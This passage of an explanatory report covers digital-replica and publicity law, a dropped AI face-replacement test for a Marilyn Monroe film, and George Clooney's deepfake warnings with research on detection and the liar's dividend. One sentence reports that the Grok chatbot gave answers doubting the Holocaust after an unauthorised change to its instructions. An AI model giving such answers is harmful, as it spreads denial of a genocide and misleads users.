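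Federal law also forbids advertisers from falsely suggesting that someone endorses a product. The dispute over Greene's photographs originally included trademark claims, but the parties dropped them, so the 2012 ruling did not decide that question. A car maker is more vulnerable to such a claim than the producer of an ordinary biographical film, because viewers who see Monroe arrive in a new Genesis may reasonably assume that her representatives made a deal with the company.

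An estate can also offer cooperation and official approval, which a producer can't get by relying on a court ruling. Monroe's estate cooperated on the exhibition at Genesis's showroom, and its approval let the car maker present the film as part of her official centenary.

Finally, a deal removes the risk of a dispute. The photographers won, but only after seven years, and Wardlaw wrote that the estate's actions had forced them into "lengthy litigation". A company about to launch an expensive car would probably rather pay for an agreement, even if its lawyers expected to win. The estate's approval is therefore weak evidence that Genesis legally needed it.

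### California's law on digital replicas

California's older law let heirs control the use of a dead celebrity's likeness on merchandise and in advertising. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, this protection lasts for 70 years after death and exempts "expressive works" such as plays, books and films. The exemption made sense when a film-maker who wanted a dead star had to hire a lookalike, but it also let a studio put a digital replica, a computer-made version of the star, into a drama without asking the heirs.

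California changed its law on the use of dead people's likenesses when the governor approved the Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1836* (2024) on 17 September 2024. *California Considers a Digital Replica Law for the Dead*, from Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, explains that the first draft covered replicas "in any manner related to the work performed by the deceased personality while living". The final version covers replicas of the dead person's voice or likeness in any expressive audiovisual work or sound recording, and has applied since 1 January 2025, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. Anyone who makes or distributes such a replica without consent owes the rights holder $10,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis.

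An AI Monroe in a short drama is very close to what the legislators had in mind. If Monroe had died a Californian, her heirs' rights would run until August 2032, and Genesis would normally have needed their consent. It might have relied on an exception for historical or biographical portrayals, which allows some fiction as long as the portrayal does not pass for an authentic recording. *Flesh Impact* uses many of Monroe's own words, but its fantasy of her at 100 would stretch the definition of biography.

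Under the older part of the law, a film can lose its exemption if it connects the dead person with a product so directly that the scene amounts to advertising. The scene in which Monroe arrives in a GV90 car might count as advertising under that rule.

None of this would have helped the estate, because the 2024 law protects whoever holds a dead person's rights, and the 2012 ruling prevents Monroe's estate from claiming those rights under California law.

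### New York's rules for the dead and for invented performers

In 2020, New York, where Monroe's estate had insisted she was domiciled, passed a law extending the right of publicity to the dead. It applies to people domiciled in the state who died on or after 29 May 2021. Monroe meets the first condition because of her executor's position on her domicile, but she died almost 59 years before the cutoff.

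On 11 December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment to that law. It took effect at once, according to Debevoise's *New York Enacts Landmark AI & Right of Publicity Laws* (2025). Engadget's *New York passes law requiring ads to disclose the use of AI* quoted her office's statement that the bill requires consent from heirs or executors for commercial use of a dead person's likeness. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026), the existing law already required consent for commercial uses, and the amendment broadened its restrictions on digital replicas. The amendment almost certainly did not bring back a right that had ended with Monroe's death in 1962, or newly require Genesis to get her estate's consent.

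Hochul signed a second law the same day, requiring advertisers to clearly disclose when an advertisement contains a "synthetic performer". The Associated Press' *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated ‘synthetic performers’* (2026) reported that the law took effect on 9 June 2026, three months before *Flesh Impact* premiered. Davis Wright Tremaine point out that it does not explain how prominent the disclosure must be.

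An AI Monroe would fall outside this law because people would recognise her. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Enacts AI Advertising Disclosure Law Focused on 'Synthetic Performers'* quotes the definition, which covers a computer-made figure that gives the impression of a human performer but does not resemble any identifiable one. The legislators were thinking of invented people replacing hired actors. A car maker would have to disclose that a woman in its New York commercial was imaginary, but this law would not require a disclosure if it used Monroe's face. MSK's *New York State Legislature’s Preliminary Response to AI* (2025) also describes an exemption connected with expressive works, though a brand film is harder to classify than an ordinary film or a commercial.

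The federal government could oppose both New York laws. On the day Hochul signed them, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light national regulation. Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026) suggests the administration may decide that the order does not cover likeness rights and advertising labels.

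### The federal NO FAKES bill

Congress has been considering a bill that would make a person's home state less important. The NO FAKES Act of 2026 would create a federal intellectual property right in an individual's voice and likeness, according to McDermott (2026), in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that online platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a sponsor, presents the bill as protection for "everyday Americans" as well as artists, in Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026).

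The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. A few senators worried that it might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech but expected to resolve this before the full Senate voted, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. In mid-July the bill was still waiting for that vote (Siler, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*), and it would also have to pass the House. Genesis published the first stills from *Flesh Impact* later in July, so the bill can hardly have affected how Gyllenhaal made the film.

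The version of the bill introduced in 2025 defined an individual as a human being "living or dead" and let heirs keep renewing rights for up to 70 years after death. If Congress passed similar wording, someone might be able to claim control of Monroe's digital replica in a future film until 2032. That would not necessarily be Authentic Brands Group. Unless the law said who should receive a right that did not exist when a person died, a court would face the same problem about Monroe's will that McMahon faced in 2007. The 2025 version also had exceptions for biographical and historical works.

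### What the actors' union requires

Contracts can also protect actors. SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, won detailed terms on digital replicas in its 2023 agreement with the film and television studios, after a strike of nearly four months. The agreement ran until 30 June 2026, and its successor may have changed those terms.

Under the 2023 terms, a producer who makes a replica with the actor's participation, for example by scanning the actor on set, needs the actor's clear consent and must give a reasonably specific description of how the production will use it. The time spent on the scan counts as work. If the replica appears in scenes the actor did not perform, the producer pays for the days the actor would have needed to film them. An actor who earns $2,000 a day should therefore receive $6,000 for replica scenes that would have taken three days to film.

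A producer can also build a replica from existing footage without the actor taking part, as Gyllenhaal's team did with Monroe. This too requires consent, but the agreement sets no minimum price, so the two sides have to negotiate one. If the actor is dead, the producer must ask the authorised representative, or the union if nobody can find one. The agreement relies on the law to determine who holds the dead actor's rights. That works well for a recent Californian star, but possibly nobody holds Monroe's. The union also has a separate contract for commercials, which could apply to a film that a car maker pays for.

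California has written part of this approach into law for living performers. A companion to its 2024 law on dead performers makes some replica clauses unenforceable if they do not describe the intended use and the performer negotiated without a lawyer or union. Fenwick's *California's New AI Laws Limit Uses of Digital Likeness* quotes Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's executive director, as saying that licensing needed "strong guardrails". These rules assume that an actor can read a proposal and refuse it, which a dead actor cannot do.

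### Whether heirs can consent for the dead

Most of these laws treat an heir's consent as sufficient. One justification is that the dead cannot defend themselves, so somebody should be able to stop an advertiser from using them to promote a product they would have hated. Relatives may also know what the person wanted, and may be hurt when a stranger uses the person's face. Hochul spoke of protecting artists "long after the credits roll".

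Soon after McMahon's ruling, the lawyer Falzone wrote in *Marilyn Monroe In The Public Domain* (2007) that he had always found such rights puzzling. Intellectual property is supposed to encourage people to create things that benefit the public, and he doubted that anyone becomes famous to secure a right for their heirs. He called the rights "a pure windfall to the heirs", who often use them to obstruct discussion of historical figures. His argument is strongest against charging for T-shirts and less convincing against a right to refuse a digital replica, which is meant to protect the dead person's reputation rather than reward fame.

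Monroe's case weakens the idea that heirs know a dead performer's wishes. She chose Lee Strasberg as an heir, and he knew her well. But Anna Strasberg married him six years after Monroe died, and control later passed to a brand management company. Consent from either is very weak evidence of what Monroe would have wanted. Her will is good evidence of who she thought should have her money, but she wrote it before anyone could have asked her about a computer-made performance.

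Other evidence of her wishes is thin and conflicting. Wardlaw ended her opinion with a line from Monroe's memoir, "I knew I belonged to the Public and to the world", and treated it as a prediction of how the dispute would end. But the memoir, written with a ghostwriter, appeared after Monroe's death, and a remark about fame is not permission to reuse her face. On the other hand, Monroe was the sole shareholder of her own production company, which suggests that she cared about controlling her work.

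Even without AI, Burstyn and Johnson speak invented lines as Monroe in *Flesh Impact*, and she never agreed to that either. But audiences know they are watching an actress's interpretation, and they can blame the actress or the director if it seems false. A convincing replica makes the performance look like Monroe's own, so viewers may think less of her if the acting is poor, although the expressions came from someone else.

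At the Venice symposium, the Italian director Giuseppe Tornatore, who made *Cinema Paradiso*, mentioned a forthcoming film with an AI version of Val Kilmer, who died in 2025. Kilmer's family approved it. According to CinemaItaliano.info's *The Future of...creativity*, Tornatore asked where this would end and imagined a parent who could talk to a dead child. He called that "a promise of immortality" and said there was a boundary people should not cross.

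Clooney was ambivalent about putting the dead in films, although headlines made his remarks sound like a demand to keep them out. *Venezia 83, Clooney teme l'AI in politica* (Mogavero, 2026) reports that he admitted it would be fascinating to direct Buster Keaton, the silent-film comedian who died in 1966. He wanted rules to keep the technology from overriding human choices, but neither account describes him proposing a particular law or saying that an heir's consent is worthless. He was more troubled that families might use AI to keep talking to someone who had died.

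## What was tried on Flesh Impact and why it was dropped

Genesis had the estate's approval and the production had licensed some of Monroe's films, so the team could go ahead with an AI Monroe. Nearly everything reported about the attempt comes from Gyllenhaal. She described it briefly at the Venice symposium on 4 September and at greater length in her interview with A Rabbit's Foot.

The symposium left little time for detail. Emily Maitlis, the British journalist who moderated the discussion, recalls in *Emily Maitlis's diary* (2026) that two panels with 14 speakers between them had an hour to ask whether AI threatens people's work or the whole of human existence. Gyllenhaal told her story about Monroe aloud, as a short anecdote, and its wording varies between news reports.

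### Monroe's face over Johnson's

The people who commissioned the film asked Gyllenhaal to consider a version in which Monroe would look exactly as she had in her thirties, about the age at which Johnson plays her. A team trained an AI system on the licensed films to lay Monroe's face over Johnson's. Gyllenhaal told A Rabbit's Foot that she never really expected this to work, but she was curious because it sounded "like magic". She looked at what the system produced, worked on it with the team, then discarded it and kept Johnson's own face.

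Gyllenhaal described face replacement, with Johnson giving the performance. The news agency AFP, in a report that CP24 carried, called the tool "AI video-generation technology", which could suggest that a computer produced whole scenes of Monroe from a written description, without an actress. AFP may have been right about the software, since many recent face-replacement systems build on generative video models. But the team used it for a narrower job, and a failure at that job is little evidence of how well the same software could generate a complete scene.

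Gyllenhaal is imprecise about technical matters. She told A Rabbit's Foot that the team tried to train a version of Monroe's face "on that prompt", but a prompt is the instruction a user gives to a model that has already been trained. On both occasions she stressed that the tool did not come from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, but that does not establish who supplied it.

Neither the name of the tool nor the company that supplied it is public. La Biennale di Venezia's festival entry for the film credits Tara DeMarco with the visual effects and lists Innocean among the producers, but names no AI company. A production might well leave out a company whose work it had cut. Innocean had already made the AI clip of Monroe and the car, so it may have arranged the test too, but that is only a guess.

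Gyllenhaal also did not say how much footage the team used, how long the work took or what it cost. It is unclear whether the team put Monroe's face on finished scenes or only on trial shots of Johnson. The rejected shots are not public, so nobody outside the production can check her judgement.

The A.V. Club mentions *Some Like It Hot* and *Niagara* only as examples of films the team might have used. If the team wanted Monroe exactly as she looked in her thirties, the best material was the only four features she completed after turning 30 in June 1956: *The Prince and the Showgirl*, *Some Like It Hot*, *Let's Make Love* and *The Misfits*. Two are in colour and two in black and white. Earlier films would have given the system more expressions and angles to learn from, but many of those would have shown her in her twenties.

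### Differences between the accounts

*Maggie Gyllenhaal scrapped idea to transform Dakota Johnson into Marilyn Monroe*, on the website Film News, has the longest continuous quotation from the symposium. It quotes Gyllenhaal as saying "I threw it away", and CP24, Screen Daily and The A.V. Club print the same words. TechRadar prints "they threw it away", which would mean someone else made the decision, perhaps the client or the technical team.

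"I" is almost certainly correct. The four reports are not all independent, since The A.V. Club took its quotations from the trade paper *Variety* and Film News may have done so too. But AFP and Screen Daily appear to have done their own reporting on the event. Gyllenhaal also told A Rabbit's Foot, "I couldn't put a machine over her face", which sounds like she is explaining her own decision.

TechRadar also cuts Gyllenhaal's quotation off mid-sentence. It ends with "All the reasons we decided to make this project to begin with", straight after her praise of Johnson. According to Film News, Screen Daily and The A.V. Club, she went on to say that those reasons were "killed off in the AI version". Without that ending, she seems to be saying that Johnson's acting was the reason for making the film, and readers miss her harshest criticism of the AI version, that it defeated the purpose of the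 project.

The accounts also differ on how strongly the client wanted AI. Gyllenhaal said at the symposium that the client "asked me to use AI", and in the interview that she "was asked to consider" it. TechRadar's headline used the word "pressured", and The A.V. Club wrote of Genesis "prodding" her. Her own words suggest she was free to refuse, and Genesis accepted a film without the AI face.

Marentic's remark to Marketing Brew about wanting real people does not strictly contradict Gyllenhaal, since the AI version would also have had a real actress performing in front of a real camera. But readers would not guess from it that the production had tried to cover that actress's face with a computer-generated one.

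Gyllenhaal said at the symposium that "we worked hard at it", but told A Rabbit's Foot that the problem became clear to her "pretty much immediately". Both can be true. A team has to collect footage and train the system before it has results, so other people may have worked for weeks before Gyllenhaal saw a result and quickly disliked it. She may also have kept going for a while despite her doubts, because the client had asked for the test. If she did reject the first results on sight, the team may have had little chance to improve them, which would make the test less informative about what the software could do.

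### What "did not work" means

Gyllenhaal could have meant that the pictures were poor, that they were acceptable but weakened Johnson's acting, or that Monroe's face was wrong for this film however well the software reproduced it. Better software would fix poor pictures and might preserve more of the acting, but it would not help if the problem was using Monroe's face.

In her published remarks, Gyllenhaal does not mention any problem with picture quality, such as flicker, blurred edges or a poor likeness of Monroe. The A.V. Club's writer says AI produces "an uncanny mimic lacquered over a human face", but this is a jibe at the technology in general, not a description of the test. Technical faults were still likely, because little suitable footage of Monroe exists and Johnson does not look much like her. Gyllenhaal may have thought them not worth mentioning to an audience of film-makers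 and artists.

At the symposium, Gyllenhaal spoke mostly about acting. She discarded the AI version because Johnson's own performance was "so much more moving, human, alive". In the interview she said the project's value lay in what Johnson was doing, and that she was "seeing in her eyes an imagined human being". Face replacement is often weak around the eyes, which would fit her description, but she did not say the AI version had this fault.

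In the interview, Gyllenhaal also gave a reason unrelated to the software's quality. She wanted to break through Monroe's "iconic performance" and imagine the private person behind it, and she said this aim "was being stopped by that tool". Monroe's public face was part of that performance, so even a perfect copy would have left viewers looking at the star again. In her statement for the festival, Gyllenhaal calls the film a tribute to Monroe that is also about Burstyn, Johnson and herself, and about being an actress in public, so hiding Johnson's face would have removed one of its subjects.

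The finished film is consistent with this. Selina Sondermann, who reviewed it for The Upcoming, noticed that Johnson and Burstyn wear soft pink lipstick instead of Monroe's trademark red, which would have been an easy way to make them look more like her. At the Busan festival in October, Gyllenhaal said that Johnson's looks were "much less important than what is happening inside her heart and her mind", according to Tracy.

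Andrew Dominik's *Blonde* (2022), which premiered at the same festival four years earlier, by contrast used make-up to pursue a close likeness. Netflix Tudum's *Here’s How ‘Blonde’ Turned Ana De Armas Into Marilyn Monroe* describes how make-up artists bleached the actress's eyebrows, shaved the middle of them and hid her dark hair under a false scalp. Her make-up artist estimated that the film needed close to 100 different looks, partly because Monroe's face had changed over the years. Make-up changes an actress's appearance but leaves her own muscles to form the expressions, so the camera still records her acting directly. Face replacement has to reconstruct those expressions on another face. Gyllenhaal could have used make-up to bring Johnson much closer to Monroe without having to reconstruct her expressions. She chose not to, so she probably had little need for a closer likeness by any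 method.

Gyllenhaal's words are much better evidence that the AI weakened the performance and did not suit the film than that the pictures were poor. The mismatch with the film is the fuller explanation, though she may have worked it out partly in hindsight. She also said that if the AI "had worked", she would have faced an ethical problem, so she could apparently imagine a version that succeeded. That does not quite fit the mismatch explanation, because if Monroe's face was wrong for the film in principle, no version could have succeeded.

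Screen Daily reports that at the symposium Gyllenhaal also praised Jessie Buckley, the star of *The Bride!*, for "bouncing off the world" and responding to the director and the actors around her, which she thought impossible to replicate. This is a reasonable objection to a fully computer-made performer who never meets the rest of the cast. It does not explain the result of the test, because Johnson was a real actress who could respond to the people around her, and the software only had to change her face.

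### Whether the test shows a limit of the technology

AFP concluded that Gyllenhaal's statement "underlines the current limitations of AI video technology". TechRadar suggested more broadly that AI clips can fool people but cannot give a director the emotional depth she wants. Both conclusions depend on a single test of an unnamed tool, for a few flashbacks in a 17-minute film.

A test that could support them would have several teams put Monroe's face on the same scenes, with enough time and money to correct the faults by hand. Viewers would watch the altered and unaltered scenes without knowing which was which, and say how much each moved them. Gyllenhaal knew which version she was watching, had expected the AI to fail, and had chosen Johnson for her acting. Her wider views on AI may also have influenced her. According to the Film News item, she told the audience that Geoffrey Hinton, the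 computer scientist often called the godfather of AI, was "ringing bells of alarm" about the technology.

Gyllenhaal is still the best authority on whether this version served her film, and directors usually choose between versions of a scene without controlled tests. But her judgement is only weak evidence of what the software could have done for another director or with a better team.

AFP was probably right that a limit exists, but researchers' tests are better evidence for it than Gyllenhaal's remarks. The tests show a trade-off between likeness and expression, and worse results when the two faces are dissimilar, as Johnson's and Monroe's are. The same research shows that the systems are improving quickly. Gyllenhaal did not say when the film's test took place, and a tool chosen early in production could have been out of date by the premiere.

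Other film-makers have been willing to use an AI version of a dead actor. *The AI revolution* (Guzmán, 2026), a survey of entertainment for the American newspaper *Newsday*, mentions a production that used an AI-generated Val Kilmer. This does not prove that the result is moving, since the film's makers may have had lower standards or a different aim. They presumably wanted audiences to feel that they were watching Kilmer, so a convincing face would be an advantage. Gyllenhaal wanted her audience to forget, at least for a moment, that they were watching the Monroe they knew, and a convincing face could make that harder.

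### The "ethical bind"

Gyllenhaal told A Rabbit's Foot that success would have put her "in an ethical bind", but did not explain the bind. She most likely meant that she would have had strong reasons of her own not to use an effect that her client had requested and Monroe's estate had approved.

The test may have been dropped partly because Monroe never had the chance to refuse. Gyllenhaal said in Busan that she related to "the way that she was consumed", and Tracy adds that she saw a hint of the same experience in every actress's life. Using an AI Monroe made for a car company would have meant consuming her face again, in a film that criticises people for doing so.

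Johnson gave Gyllenhaal another reason to hesitate. The A.V. Club's writer thought the test might seem insulting to Johnson because it implied that her own face was not good enough. Johnson had also taken a public position on AI before the film, as the headline of Good's *Dakota Johnson explains why art must always be made by humans* indicates. She blamed the commercial failure of one of her films on decisions driven by algorithms instead of artists. Gyllenhaal did not say what Johnson thought of the test or whether she saw the result.

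At the symposium, Gyllenhaal also described a separate proposal that troubled her. Someone she respects had asked her, "theoretically", to consider inviting actors who trust her to hand over their likenesses for a film. She called this a completely different way of thinking from her own. AFP presented the story as evidence that AI companies are trying to license actors' images. That may well be true, but she described only one hypothetical question from an unnamed person. Her account does show that she saw actors' trust in her as something she could abuse, and this was probably on her mind when she considered covering Johnson's face.

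The remark about the bind also shows that Gyllenhaal did not reject AI on principle. She agreed to try it and judged the result a failure, so she never had to decide whether to use a successful one. Quoting her as a director who refused to revive a dead star credits her with a decision she did not have to make. The failure also spared her an awkward conversation with her client, which is a small reason to be cautious about how readily she reached her verdict.

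### Her environmental objection

According to The A.V. Club, Gyllenhaal was in no hurry to use AI again, and cited "environmental" concerns and its "creative shortcomings". The article jokes about guzzling "untold gallons of water" to adjust Johnson's eyebrows, but gives no measurements. Screen Daily reports that other speakers at the symposium also raised AI's effect on the environment.

Nobody can calculate the energy used for *Flesh Impact* without knowing the tool and how long it ran, but a research system gives a sense of scale. LivingSwap, the face-replacement system designed for film-like clips, took about two weeks to train on eight high-end chips. If each chip drew 700 watts, a typical maximum for hardware of this kind, the total would be

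8 × 0.7 kW × 336 hours ≈ 1,900 kWh

An average American household uses about that much electricity in two months. The 1,900 kWh figure is an estimate that leaves out cooling, the rest of the computer equipment, and the training of the general video model that LivingSwap started from. Training that model would have taken far more energy, though that energy use is spread across many users. Fitting a small adapter to Monroe's face would probably have used much less than 1,900 kWh.

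The electricity used for one short film was probably modest. The objection is stronger against the industry as a whole, if thousands of productions generate shots many times over and throw most of them away. It also has some force against face replacement. A film made entirely by computer could at least save the energy needed for travel, sets and lights. Putting Monroe's face on Johnson saves none of this, because Johnson still has to perform the scene for a camera, so the AI version added to the energy used by the ordinary production.

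### How critics received Johnson's performance

The critics saw only the version with Johnson's own face, so their reviews can show whether viewers accepted her as Monroe despite the limited resemblance, but not whether this version was better than the AI one. Neither Sondermann, in The Upcoming, nor Lida Bach, in Cineccentric, complains about the lack of resemblance or mentions the AI test.

But neither critic was especially excited by Johnson. Bach, who ranked Johnson far behind Burstyn, gave the film three stars. Sondermann writes that Gyllenhaal deliberately concentrates on Burstyn's "resilient beauty" instead of lingering on the younger Monroe. Tracy describes Johnson as appearing in "ghostly flashes". AI would therefore have altered a fairly small part of the film, and not the part that most impressed the reviewers. Gyllenhaal was comparing Johnson with the AI version when she called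 her "moving, human, alive", while the critics were comparing her with Burstyn, who has most of the film to herself.

Bach's praise for Burstyn somewhat supports Gyllenhaal's view of resemblance. Bach says Burstyn embodies Monroe despite "all physical differences" and put decades of being watched into the part. But Burstyn's task was easier in one respect, because she played a Monroe nobody has ever seen, whereas anyone who knows *Some Like It Hot* can compare Johnson with the real one.

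## George Clooney's warning about AI fakes of himself

The AI Monroe had to satisfy a director who could compare it with Johnson's own performance, while a fake news clip only has to fool people who glance at it on a phone and have nothing to compare it with. In Venice, Clooney claimed that people will believe fake clips and stop believing real ones. Experiments support the first claim fairly well, but support for the second is much weaker, at least for video.

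### What Clooney said in Venice

Clooney received the festival's career award, a Golden Lion, on the evening of 2 September, and spoke to journalists beforehand. According to Screen Daily, he said he had seen fake videos of himself, and that he meant "news stories", not films. He asked what would happen if a government that might not be "altogether bright" saw a video of Vladimir Putin announcing a nuclear strike. At the same press conference, he brought up the word "kakistocracy", meaning government by the worst people (Bahr, 2026, *Venice Film Festival opens with Rupert Murdoch film, Clooney and geopolitics*).

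Clooney was just as worried about real footage being dismissed as fake, which he said anyone can do once people get used to wondering whether videos are true. *Clooney tells Venice festival that AI threatens film and journalism* (Balmer, 2026) presents this as his own argument, but Screen Daily's wording suggests that he was partly passing on what a leading figure in AI had told him a few days earlier.

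He also predicted that fakes would fool good journalists, who would lose their standing after one mistake. In a transcript published as Atlas News' *X057-ITALIA GEORGE CLOONEY EN VENECIA* (2026), he said people have long been told not to believe everything they read, but it is harder to convince them not to believe everything they see. He said developers were "working furiously" on the problem, but he had not noticed much success.

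When a journalist asked whether AI scared him, Clooney said he would like to avoid "being in a tampon commercial 20 years after I'm dead". The joke is about permission more than deception, since viewers would presumably know he was dead. His heirs could refuse permission where California's law applied.

At the Venice symposium on 4 September, Clooney described the videos of himself and Barack Obama "talking about insane things that we never did", TechRadar reported. He accepted that people would take these as a joke, then returned to the Putin example and asked how anyone would know that video was fake. ynet's *George Clooney on AI’s threat to Hollywood* reports that he had used the same example, and the joke about the commercial, in an online interview in late 2025. That November he also called fakes of himself "dangerous for your family", according to Geo News' *George Clooney reacts to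 his fake AI videos online*, so his Venice warning was not a reaction to a new incident.

On AI regulation, Clooney also said he did not know that "you want government to be regulating this", and made fun of a "94-year-old Chuck Grassley" asking Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, how to turn a computer on. The date of these remarks is less certain, because AV Club's *George Clooney doesn't trust the government to regulate AI*, published on 4 September, says only that he was speaking at Venice. He could have made them at the symposium, at the press conference, or at a public masterclass on 3 September, listed in La Biennale di Venezia's *Masterclasses of the 2026 Venice Film Festival at the Match Point Arena* (2026).

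Grassley, the Republican senator who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, was in fact 92. His committee had approved the NO FAKES bill in June, so the joke is a little unfair when it comes to deepfakes. Clooney did not say who should regulate AI instead.

He also predicted that Holocaust denial would have "the same weight in AI as facts", a concern about the answers AI systems give rather than fake videos. In at least one case, in May 2025, answers from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, cast doubt on whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

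### Who owns the channels of news

Clooney told the symposium that he was "infinitely more concerned" about AI's effect on how people find information than about its effect on film. According to Screen Daily, he complained that the world's richest men own Facebook, Twitter (now X) and *The Washington Post*. The moderator, Maitlis, recalls near agreement among the speakers that the conflict was between about five extremely rich men and everyone else. She asked Clooney whether he would refuse to work with companies such as Amazon, but her diary does not record his answer.

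A few days later, at a film summit in France, he said these owners also fear a government that might use its broadcasting regulator against them. As an example of self-censorship, he said Amazon had cancelled a film for fear of upsetting Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and that another company had picked it up (The Ankler's *George Clooney on AI & Tech's Takeover* has the full interview). He had been more hopeful at the Venice press conference, where he said information "will find its way out".

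Who owns these companies matters because they decide which videos spread and whether to label or remove them. But a change of owner would not by itself help viewers recognise a fake.

### Whether people believe fake videos

*Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. People were right about 55.5 per cent of the time across text, sound, pictures and video, and 57.3 per cent for video alone. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for video ran from 47.8 to 66.6 per cent, so the researchers could not rule out that people were guessing. Training or help from software raised accuracy to about 65 per cent.

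Most of those experiments used fakes that now look old. In January 2026 Runway, the AI company that had worked with Lionsgate, published a test of its newer video model. It showed 1,043 people 20 short clips each, half real and half generated. They were right 57.1 per cent of the time, and 99 people scored at least 15 out of 20. If everyone had guessed at random, about 22 would have scored that well, so some people could tell the difference, but not many. Participants did better on clips of people than on clips of animals or buildings. Runway sells the model, so it had an interest in a result like this, but the 57.1 per cent figure is very close to the one for older fakes.

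In 2025 the identity-checking company iProov announced that only 0.1 per cent of the 2,000 people it tested in Britain and the United States had classified every real and fake item correctly. This widely repeated figure sounds far worse partly because a perfect score is a harsh standard. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time has only about an 11 per cent chance of getting ten items in a row right, because 0.8 to the tenth power is about 0.11.

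Practice and close attention seem to help people spot AI fakes. *Video Reality Test* (2025) used AI imitations of ASMR videos, which are close-up clips of soothing sounds such as tapping or slicing. Human experts correctly told real videos from fakes 81.25 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the best AI model.

Participants in all these tests knew that some clips were fake, while people scrolling through a news feed usually have no such warning. But people at home can check whether any news organisation has reported the same event, which most experiments do not allow.

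People can also fail to spot a fake without believing its message. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested belief more directly in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*. They hired an impersonator of the American senator Elizabeth Warren and put Warren's face on the performance, the technique Gyllenhaal's team tried with Monroe and Johnson. In experiments with a nationally representative sample of 5,750 Americans, nearly half of those who saw a fake video believed in a scandal that had never happened, but about as many believed it when they read it or heard it in audio.

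Clooney is therefore right that a fake video can deceive a large share of its audience. The experiment provides weaker evidence that video is uniquely dangerous, though the researchers made their fakes before the newest video models appeared.

Fraudsters have already used fakes of Clooney to steal money. In 2025 a woman in Argentina found what looked like his verified Facebook account, then received messages addressed to her personally, including one asking whether she had a fan club card. IBTimes UK reports that the scammer sent her videos in which Clooney seemed to speak to her directly, and that she lost £10,000. OECD's *AI Deepfake Scam Impersonates George Clooney* (2025), an entry in a public record of AI incidents, lists a headline that puts the loss at US$15,000.

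Something close to the Putin example happened in June 2023, when hackers broadcast a fake address by Putin on radio and television stations in Russian regions near Ukraine. In it, he seemed to declare martial law and a general mobilisation. The Kremlin quickly called it a hack, and no mobilisation or mass panic followed.

The American government could check a video announcing a nuclear strike even more easily, because its satellites detect the heat of missile launches. The danger would be greater for governments without such satellites, and for ordinary people. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and American share prices briefly fell by about 0.3 per cent before officials denied the story. The fake video in Clooney's example would therefore more plausibly cause a short panic than a nuclear war.

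### The liar's dividend

Clooney claims that people will dismiss real footage. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing a true recording as fake. They pointed out that a liar's denial becomes more believable as the public learns more about deepfakes, so warnings like Clooney's could add slightly to the problem he describes.

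Some of this doubt is reasonable, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a politician took a bribe. If it happened, there is a 50 per cent chance that a video of it will surface. If it did not happen, there is a 0.5 per cent chance that somebody will release a convincing fake. When a video appears, the probability that the politician is guilty is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.005) ≈ 96%

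Now suppose fakes become so easy to make that the 0.5 per cent rises to 10 per cent:

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 56%

The numbers are invented, but they show how the same video can lose most of its value as evidence even if it is genuine. A careful voter would want supporting evidence, such as a witness or a bank record.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (first published online in 2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians benefit. Participants saw a report of a real scandal involving a politician, followed by a response written by the researchers. In some versions, the politician said that misinformation was everywhere and nobody could know what was true. In others, the politician blamed opponents and asked supporters to rally round. The researchers then measured participants' support for the politician.

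When participants had read about the scandal, both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician among different partisan groups, and did so more than apologising or staying silent. The denials had little effect when participants had seen the scandal on video. They did not lower people's general trust in the media.

These experiments are the best evidence on Clooney's claim, and they count against the part that concerned him most, because denials mostly failed against video. His phrase "poison the well" also implies a general loss of trust, which did not appear in the experiments. However, participants saw only one denial. The study also appeared before convincing AI video became widely available, so it cannot show whether the effect is stronger now. It could well be, since someone who has spent a year watching AI clips may be readier to believe that a real one is fake.

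An earlier study further supports his argument about trust. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a well-known fake video in which Obama insults Donald Trump. About 16 per cent believed Obama had said it, while about a third were unsure. The unsure viewers also reported less trust in news on social media.

Barari, Lucas and Munger asked participants to sort real clips of politicians from fake ones. Participants' political party made a large difference to how well they recognised the real clips, but not the fakes. People may therefore reject a real video mainly when it embarrasses their own side, which would limit the liar's dividend to people who already want to believe the denial.

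Public figures have tried it. In September 2025 reporters asked Trump about a video of a bag being thrown from a White House window. He said it was probably AI, although his staff had already treated it as genuine. He also joked that he might blame AI if something bad happened. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers argued that recorded remarks by Elon Musk about the company's driver-assistance system might be deepfakes. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and tentatively ordered Musk to testify about the remarks. Neither denial seems to have achieved much, but both were easy to check. A recording from an anonymous source, with no other witnesses, would be much easier to dismiss.

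### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

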